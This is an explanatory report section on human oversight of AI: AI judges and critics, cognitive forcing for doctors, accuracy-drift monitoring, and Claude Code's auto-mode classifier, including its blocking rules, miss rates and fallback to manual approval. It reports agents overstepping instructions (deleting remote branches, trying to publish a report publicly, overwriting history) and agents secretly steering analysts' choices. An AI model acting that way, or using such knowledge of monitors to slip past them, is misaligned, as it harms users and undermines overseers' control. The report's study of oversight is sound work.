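The comparison within one person is the study's strongest evidence, because it rules out differences in strictness between people. It shows that the findings can change one reviewer's marks a great deal, but not how large the effect would be for reviewers in general.

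Agarwaal and colleagues give a 95% interval of 24 to 39 points for the gap between 58% and 26%, but they calculated it by resampling ads, not people. The interval shows how much the gap might vary with other ads from the same 20 products, but not with other reviewers. The five reviewers also worked for the company that built the judges, and outside reviewers might be more or less willing to trust the judges.

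A better test would show many reviewers half the ads with findings and half without, in random order, and compare their marks with labels from people who never saw the findings. The company has published its scenes, findings and reviewers' marks, so other researchers could add those labels.

### EduPanel and doubts that change nothing

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in an AI judge's scores for teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own, from 1 to 5 on ten aspects such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The instructions warned that the judge could be wrong but did not mention planted errors. Dong and colleagues had changed the judge's score by at least two points in 26 usable cases.

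The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning they rated their agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also doubted 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Even when the planted score was off by four points, the full length of the scale, they caught only 55%.

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is 10%. If 50 of 1,000 AI scores were wrong, experts with these rates would doubt 22 of the wrong scores and 95 of the correct ones, so fewer than one in five of their doubts would be justified.

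The experts revised only 21% of their ratings when the judge's score was a planted error and 17% when it was about right. Few revisions can be a good sign, because keeping one's own rating is often the correct response to a wrong suggestion. But in a workplace where the AI's score takes effect unless someone objects, a wrong score will stand if the expert who doubts it says nothing. An organisation could send every score that an expert doubts to a second person, and Dong and colleagues also suggest using disagreement as a signal for further review.

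The judge sometimes flagged faults that the experts had missed. For example, it flagged a video on cell division that placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, although all 12 experts had accepted the explanation.

The experts' average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the judge's scores. However, a researcher had set those reference ratings after reading the AI's comments, and the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against references built solely from the experts' blind ratings. Agreement among the experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on a scale similar to kappa. Dong and colleagues call this independent evidence that the judge makes ratings more consistent, but the experts had all read the same comments. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so practice may explain part of both changes.

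### Specific flags and vague ones

A vague flag marks an output as doubtful, while a specific one names the suspected fault. In the insurance office, the clerk has to check everything in a letter that has only a red mark on it, but if a note says that the letter gives 30 days and the policy allows 60, she can go straight to one line of one document.

Specific flags can save much of the checking time. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) studied warnings from software that searches code for bugs without running it. Reviewers needed about 10 minutes to decide whether a warning was real, but only about 3 when a language model explained it. Even partly inaccurate explanations helped people work faster. However, faster decisions are not necessarily more accurate, and an explanation can mislead reviewers, as happened in the fact-checking experiment at DeepMind.

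*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each flag identifies a single claim. The system checks comments from peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on each other's papers. A language model that has not read the paper first rewrites a comment as a few explicit premises. A cheaper model then reads the paper and estimates the probability that each premise is true. The comment's score is the lowest of these probabilities, because one false premise is enough to make the comment wrong.

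In one example, a reviewer's comment depended on the premise that the paper had no summary of its takeaways. The system gave this premise a probability of 4%, and the paper's authors replied that each experiment section ended with such a summary. A person who received this flag could check it by reading the ends of those sections.

Song and colleagues tested flagging in a simulation, without human participants, using 6,466 comments on language-technology papers. Of these comments, 4.8% contained a factual error. Errors were two to three times as common among the 5% of comments that the system rated most suspicious as among comments picked at random, so only about 10–14% of the flagged comments contained an error (flag precision). The system flagged 10–15% of the comments with errors (flag recall). In another simulation, reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper would have turned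 up a comment with an error for 40% of the papers that had one, compared with 29% if GPT-5.5 had chosen the comments.

These figures measure where the flags appear. They don't show whether people who see the refuted premise judge the comment better or faster, or how they react when most flags are false.

A specific flag can also be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. Song and colleagues had three people trace 50 false alarms from these papers to their causes. They traced 58% to the first step, where the rewritten premise added to the reviewer's comment, blurred it or changed what it referred to. A person who checks only the premise may correctly find that it is false and wrongly conclude that the reviewer made a mistake. Showing the original comment next to the premise would help the person see where the two differ.

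### CriticGPT and later experiments on code review

OpenAI had tried specific flags for computer code two years earlier. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to quote passages from code that ChatGPT had written and explain what was wrong with them. For much of the training, contractors hid subtle bugs in the code, described each one, and then rated how well different critiques had found them.

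CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the contractors did. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than reviews written without it. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they improved the reviews mainly by removing incorrect comments.

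McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. They could adjust the critiques' length to trade one against the other, but did not know which balance would help reviewers most.

They also ran the critic on answers that a first contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer with the critique found a serious fault in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of flawless-rated answers similarly poorly. The critiques seem to have revealed real faults, but part of the difference may come from contractors believing the critiques.

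The code samples were short, and the planted bugs differed from a model's natural errors. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment with 29 developers, some of whom started from a review written by ChatGPT. Those who did so did not find a larger number of serious faults than those who worked without it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which reviewers given such reviews found more minor faults, but saved no time and were no more confident. Reviewers also need time to read an AI's comments and check them against the code.

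Newer models still flag faults that don't exist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports "systematic overcorrection" when language models judge whether code meets its requirements, and biases when the prompt asks for an explanation and a fix. Asking for a fix may suggest to the model that something is broken.

The experiment with 29 developers also recorded where people looked. Those who worked alone commented on widely different parts of the code, while those who started from the AI's review mostly kept to the places it flagged. If a team gives all its reviewers the same AI findings, they may therefore check less of the code overall than they would without them.

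## Doctors working with an AI whose accuracy falls

A finding from an AI judge points the reviewer to a particular fault, while other prompts ask her to think harder without telling her where to look. A hospital can warn doctors that its AI makes mistakes, delay the AI's answer, or require doctors to record their own diagnosis first. None of these measures needs software that recognises its own errors, so they might still help when the AI gets worse for a reason nobody foresaw, such as a faulty update or a new scanner.

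A delay or a required first judgment is a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision and makes a person reason about the case. Medicine already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

### Three ways to slow people down

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 online participants, who were not doctors. For each picture of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures.

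In one forcing design, participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. In a third, they had to make a decision before seeing it and could then revise their decision. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove. The middle column is an estimate from the other two.

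| | All pictures | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | about 40% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | about 72% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | about 67% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right choices, but participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. Participants followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% of the time with the ordinary ones. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer requiring a first judgment over imposing a delay.

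Forcing hardly changed accuracy across all the pictures. The estimates suggest it made people reject some correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, and the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

### When forcing pays

The balance depends on the AI's accuracy. If people kept responding to right and wrong suggestions at the rates in the table, their accuracy with an AI that is right a share a of the time would be

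accuracy = a × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

| AI accuracy | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| 50% | 44% | 40% | 47% |
| 25% | 47% | 24% | 37% |

On these figures, forcing beats the ordinary designs once the AI's accuracy falls below about 79%. Below about 45%, people would do better without the AI than with forcing. Forcing does slightly worse than the ordinary designs while the AI works well, but its advantage is larger when the AI works badly. The calculation assumes that people keep trusting a failing AI as much as a good one. If they noticed the decline and relied on it less, they would lose less than the table shows.

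Forcing designs have other drawbacks. Participants rated them as more complex than the ordinary designs, though not as significantly harder to work with. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chooses the design its staff prefer may choose the one that protects patients least. With a 30-second delay per image, a doctor who reads 100 images a day would also spend 50 minutes waiting, unless she used the time to examine the images.

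The benefit also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the best substitute, from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient.

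### First judgments in medical trials

Forcing interventions have worked less well in clinical decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

A first judgment may protect a reviewer from the AI's mistakes only if she has good grounds for that judgment. Someone who can see rice on a plate has a reason to reject an AI output that omits it. A reviewer can't immediately check a prediction of violence, so she may still think the AI is more likely to be right than her own first answer. This explanation is only a possibility, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

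Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders directly with 70 American physicians. The physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work as a partner. In one group the AI gave its diagnosis first, and in the other the physician did. The AI then listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

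| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points or more. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Among physicians who followed the instructions, those who went before the AI also took longer, about 12 minutes a case instead of 10.5.

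A first judgment may still be a useful safeguard despite these results. The AI alone scored 87%, with no planted errors in its answers, so physicians usually gained by following it. The meal experiment suggests that forcing does little good when the AI is this accurate. A hospital that tests its review procedure only while the AI is working well may therefore drop a step it would need later.

Advice can also do harm. In the physician-first group, physicians' scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Part of their average gain may be due to considering the case a second time, because the 75% baseline came from the same physicians' first answers.

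Asking the doctor first can make the AI less independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor went first, compared with 3% of those where the AI went first. Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI had anchored on what the doctor wrote. If so, its agreement is poor evidence that the doctor is right. A hospital can avoid this by recording the doctor's judgment but withholding it from the AI until the AI has given its own.

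Showing people only part of the reasoning is a milder form of forcing, because they have to complete the rest themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this outside medicine, with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected short texts. People relied less on wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and least with full explanations. Answers to both tasks are quick to check; for example, anyone can add up the lengths along a path. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

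### General warnings and traffic lights

Warnings that the AI can be wrong are easy to add, but participants in the DeepMind fact-checking experiment relied too much on wrong verdicts despite several of them. Doctors with longer training can also be misled. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave sound advice to one group and advice with serious, deliberately planted errors to the other. About 70% consulted it, and the group with the flawed advice did significantly worse.

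Signal detection theory helps explain why general warnings are weak. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory measures how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones separately from how much suspicion she needs before she objects. A warning may lead her to object on less suspicion without making her better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

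Suppose a doctor reviews 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Her suspicion varies from case to case, but on average it is one standard deviation higher for wrong recommendations than for right ones. At her usual threshold, she objects to 5 of the wrong ones and about 14 of the 90 right ones. After a warning, she lowers her threshold by half a standard deviation and objects to about 7 wrong ones and 28 right ones. She catches two more errors but raises 14 more false alarms, and if those tire her, she may drift back to her old threshold.

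A prompt that differs from case to case can improve her ability to tell the two apart. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a randomised trial, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked on six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The system averaged the ratings from three language models from different families.

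Physicians with these prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial combined a general cue with a case-specific flag, the traffic light, so it can't show which one helped. If most of the improvement came from the traffic light, the result supports flagging more than warnings. The benefit would then also depend on the three models continuing to detect errors. A green light on a wrong recommendation could reassure a doctor, as a missing mark seems to reassure radiologists.

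### One wrong answer and a worse system

A doctor needs evidence about only one patient to spot a wrong output, but she has to compare the AI's recent error rate with its earlier one to notice that it has become less accurate. That comparison requires many cases and some way of learning which answers were wrong. A doctor who catches an error cannot tell from that case alone whether it is one of the few she should expect or the start of a decline.

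A doctor needs to know the AI's current accuracy even to use her own judgment well. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of doctors who are right in 80% of cases overseeing an AI that is right in 90%. If each case has two possible answers and the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's, the two disagree in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of cases. The AI is right in 69% of those disagreements, so without further evidence the doctor should accept its answer.

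If the AI's accuracy falls to 70%, the doctor and the AI disagree in 38% of cases, and the AI is right in only 37% of those, so she should keep her own answer. But she can't tell from a single disagreement whether the AI's accuracy has fallen, so making her own judgment first doesn't protect her patients if she still abandons it because of the AI's past record.

A doctor can't reliably tell from her own cases that the AI has become less accurate. In 20 cases, she should expect about five disagreements with the good AI and between seven and eight with the worse one. But even with the good AI, about one in eight sets of 20 cases would have eight or more disagreements by chance. A hospital that pools 1,000 cases would expect 260 disagreements before the decline and 380 after it, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

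Selective review can completely hide a decline in accuracy. Suppose the insurance office's AI starts writing 60 faulty letters a day instead of 20, and the software flags none of the extra 40. The clerk still finds about as many faults among her 80 letters as before, so she has no reason to suspect a problem. The colleague who reads one in eight of the unflagged letters would notice quickly, because he would find four or five faults a day instead of one every two or three days.

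### Monitoring across many cases

Software can do the counting that individual reviewers cannot. The available measures detect different kinds of decline.

| What the hospital tracks | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answers on a fixed set of known cases | A fault introduced by an update | A change in patients or equipment |
| The share of patients the AI rates as abnormal | A sudden shift in its answers | New missed cases and new false alarms that cancel out |
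| Disagreements with doctors' first judgments | A change in the AI or the doctors | Errors that both make |
| Later confirmed diagnoses | A real fall in accuracy | A recent fall, because confirmation takes time |

Even if requiring doctors to make a first judgment doesn't improve their immediate decisions, it gives the hospital a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them. The hospital can use this record to count how often doctors disagree with the AI. Final decisions are less useful for this count, because a doctor who accepts an AI error is counted as agreeing with it.

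The hospital also needs a rule for deciding when a run of errors is too long. One option is the cumulative sum chart, which E. S. Page described in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) for use in industry. For an AI that should be wrong in 10% of cases, with an alarm meant for a rise to 30%, the score after each verified case is

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + step)

Each verified case adds ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) = 1.10 to the score if the AI was wrong and ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9) = −0.25 if it was right. At the expected error rate of 10%, the score keeps falling back to zero. At 30%, it rises by about 0.15 a case on average, so an alarm set at 4 would usually sound within a few dozen verified cases. With a lower threshold, the alarm would sound sooner but there would be more false alarms.

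An alarm achieves little unless someone is required to act on it. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends that organisations test reviewers with planted errors and set thresholds at which decisions must pass from the machine to people. A hospital could decide in advance to hide the AI's answers after an alarm until engineers have found the cause. Doctors would then read every case unaided, which would take longer but spare them from having to resist the AI's wrong suggestions.

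---

**This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.** The heart-sound study is missing. According to the researcher's note, the tool blocked the publisher's page as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, and you need to confirm whether the earlier copy can be used. I saw no confirmation, so I used neither that copy nor Neely's summary of its results. If you approve the copy, the section still needs the study's design, the accuracy by block, the number of physicians who noticed the decline, and the mismatched sound and picture.

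## Permission prompts in a coding agent

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model checks the agent's actions. After it has blocked several of them, the software goes back to asking the user about each action. Similarly, a hospital that hides its AI's answers after an alarm returns every decision to its doctors.

Claude Code once needed approval by default for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system, such as one that deletes a folder), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This kind of arrangement is called human-in-the-loop. Users accepted 93% of the prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people who approve prompts all day stop paying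 close attention to what they approve.

Many users had already turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which let the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. So even before the default changed, few users were carefully reading every command.

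Auto mode came out in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plans and required an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Recent versions of Claude Code also start in auto mode on other plans when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

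### What the classifier reads and blocks

In auto mode, the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because version control lets the user review those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one. The software suspends any user rule that would let arbitrary commands skip this check.

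The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier, for example, that the user implicitly agreed to a deletion. It also removes the results of earlier commands, since a file or web page may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier got worse at stopping unauthorised actions when it received all this material. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

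More than twenty default rules tell the classifier to block actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, use code or passwords the agent has no reason to trust, or bypass review on shared systems. The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on a remote server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the local copies.

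Each check has up to two stages. A fast filter that leans towards blocking looks at the action first, and the model reasons about the action only if the filter flags it. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. However, adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

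In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something in the session as permission. For instance, it took a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the request did not mention.

The 17% may be too low, because the 52 actions were all ones that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. With only 52 cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could also be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

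### When the user is asked

Most blocks require nothing from the user. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way, or it asks the user for permission. In one session at Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it has no interface for asking the user, it stops instead.

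Auto mode is therefore only partly human-at-the-loop, since most flags go back to the agent. This protects the user from false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. With the error rates from March, the classifier would block about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five in six blocks would be mistakes. The agent only has to try again after a block, but a user who had to judge all 48 would soon get used to approving them.

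The two limits count blocks regardless of how serious each one is. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach twenty mistaken blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. Three in a row would almost never happen if the mistakes were independent, but one misunderstanding can cause several. Help Net Security notes that the classifier may block routine uploads to a company's own storage until an administrator marks that storage as trusted. A dangerous command that the classifier allows does not count towards either limit, so it never triggers a prompt to the user.

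Anthropic could instead have asked the user about every block. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contain at least one block, so the prompts would be rare enough for users to read. But a user who left the agent to work overnight would find it waiting for an answer.

Anthropic filters its own agents' activity even more before a person looks. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that a monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach people. Approving a billion decisions by hand, at five seconds each, would have taken about 8,700 full-time reviewers the whole month. The figures do not show how many harmful actions passed both systems.

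### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

To find out how well people use permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

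Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers blocked. The rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and these reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

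The testers added so little partly because they tended to block the same commands as the classifier. They blocked 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed instead of 6. In the catch-rate formula, r is 0.89, d1 is 1 because the classifier's blocks need no reviewer, and d2 is about 0.05.

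The same table shows a risk in having the classifier only flag commands and leave the decision to the user. If the testers had treated flagged commands like ordinary prompts, they would have stopped 137 of the 1,053, or 13%. People would probably do better if they rarely saw a prompt and were told why the software flagged the command. The trial did not test that arrangement, so it supports automatic blocking more directly than it supports human review of flagged actions.

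Testers also did worse in long sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit would explain this, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

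### How much the trial can support

Anthropic studied its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. No independent group has repeated the trial, though readers can check the comparison using the published counts.

The testers had no stake in the code. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, and also knows better which folders matter. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more attentive than a developer who has been approving prompts for months. If real developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch only 54%. They would need to catch about six and a half times as many to match the classifier.

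Reviewers would need to do much less to be a useful addition to the classifier. A reviewer who caught half of the 116 commands the classifier missed would raise the combined catch rate to 94.5%. The gain in the trial was small because its reviewers caught only one in twenty, so it can't be used to estimate the gain from careful reviewers.

All the planted errors were also clearly dangerous commands unrelated to the user's request, which the classifier is built to stop. It has more trouble when the user asked for something similar, as the misses in March showed. It also doesn't check for ordinary bugs, because edits inside the project folder skip it. Most published loops for coding agents leave those bugs to automatic checks. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, 70% of the 50 loops relied mainly on tests or fixed rules, 22% on a model's judgment, and one loop on a person.

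A reviewer who rejected every command would have scored 100% in this trial. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the same sessions, so the comparison does not show how well either one let harmless commands through. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March suggests that the classifier did not achieve its result by blocking everything.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have done different kinds of work in each. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

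The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 100 manual ones and 300 automatic ones. About 6 of the flagged manual sessions (6.3%) and 7 of the flagged automatic ones (2.4%) would then be harmful. Auto mode would have a lower harm rate among flagged sessions but slightly more harmful sessions overall. Anthropic does not report the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

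### Why people read plans

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Users who approve commands with little attention evidently do read at least some of the plans.

A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and users can compare it with what they wanted without opening a file. To judge a command, they may need to know what a folder contains or who else uses a server. Plans also arrive less often, when the user has a decision to make anyway, while permission prompts interrupt other work dozens or hundreds of times a day. If two plans in five need changing, a reader expects to find something to change. Dangerous commands are so rare that people looking for them are more likely to miss them, which is known as the prevalence effect. Anthropic has not tested any of these explanations.

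But a user may reject a plan only because they have thought of an extra feature. The 39% includes both changes of mind and caught errors, and nobody knows how often users would notice a dangerous step in a plan. Anthropic could find out by planting dangerous steps in plans, as it did with the commands.

Approving a plan also doesn't settle which commands the agent will run. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. If the plan includes "remove old branches", the user may approve it without knowing that the agent will delete them from the shared server. Users can catch a wrong goal by reading the plan, but someone or something still has to check the actions.

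Discussing a plan with the agent does not guarantee an independent judgment either. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, and Anthropic had secretly instructed each agent to favour a randomly selected option. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. If no analyst deliberately went against the agent, this implies that the agent's preference determined about 72% of the choices, and that the analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whichever option it favoured.

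Having a prior opinion only partly protected analysts from an agent's influence. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. In their explanations, 77% reused the agent's arguments and 15% credited it. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The trial covered one task with agents instructed to argue, and it does not show how analysts would respond to a bad suggestion. It does suggest that a user who discusses a plan with an agent at length can end up adopting the agent's view.

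### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which predates auto mode. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of the agent's work steps.

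Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Users who approve each step have little need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. In this report's terms, users move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop as they gain experience. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences. Users who stayed for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

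The interruption rate is encouraging because it shows that these users had not stopped watching the agent. But it doesn't measure the share of harmful actions that users stop, since a user may interrupt because the agent is slow or has misunderstood the task. Interrupting works best against mistakes that develop over several steps, because a single command can delete a database before anyone presses a key.

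### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

In an August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents, besides tiring users, erodes the abilities that supervision requires. The user has to pursue a goal and watch for the agent's errors at the same time, while the agent produces more text and commands than anyone can follow. As the agent takes over the work, the user gets less practice at it and knows less about the state of the project. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar effect in industry an irony of automation, because operators lose practice and are then least prepared when they have to step in.

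Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk in training. If a company treats a user's approval as evidence of good work, a tired user who approves a confident summary rewards the agent for writing confident summaries. Later versions could then produce work that is easier to approve but harder to check, even if no developer intended it.

They propose several remedies. The software could require explicit verification before consequential actions, or batch related actions so that the user can judge them together. Employers could rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work without AI, and plant known errors to detect when a reviewer has stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate employees.

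Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, so someone has to follow its plan as it unfolds. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but say that a tired reader may not use them and that an explanation can make a wrong action look right.

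The evidence for short-term decline is better than the evidence for a lasting loss of skill. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial happened within single sessions, and a night's sleep might reverse it. For lasting loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely on evidence from other kinds of automation, developers' own reports, and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They do not cite a study that spent months following people who supervise agents and measured how many errors they caught.

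Auto mode removes the repetitive prompts they criticise, but it could make Bainbridge's problem worse. A user who has approved nothing for three hours gets manual control back just when the agent has run into trouble, and may have little idea what it was doing. If Claude Code then asks about one command after another, the user is again facing the kind of prompt that testers mostly approved. Showing the blocked actions together, with the reasons, would fit the proposal for batch review and give the user a better chance of seeing what has gone wrong.

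### Which actions still need a person

Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in its documentation it suggests manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

The cost rule for reviews, p × d × L > c, gives some support to this advice. Suppose a developer's ten-second look at a command costs 25 cents, and one command in 10,000 is dangerous. If the developer catches as few dangerous commands as the testers did, looking at every command pays only if a dangerous one would cost more than about $18,000. Once the classifier has removed most of the danger, that threshold rises to about $440,000. Losing a production database can cost that much, unlike deleting a test file. A reviewer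 who caught more of the classifier's misses in the same time would lower the second threshold.

Some users already divide their work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who uses auto mode for all his own coding. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he turns auto mode off and checks each review before it goes out.

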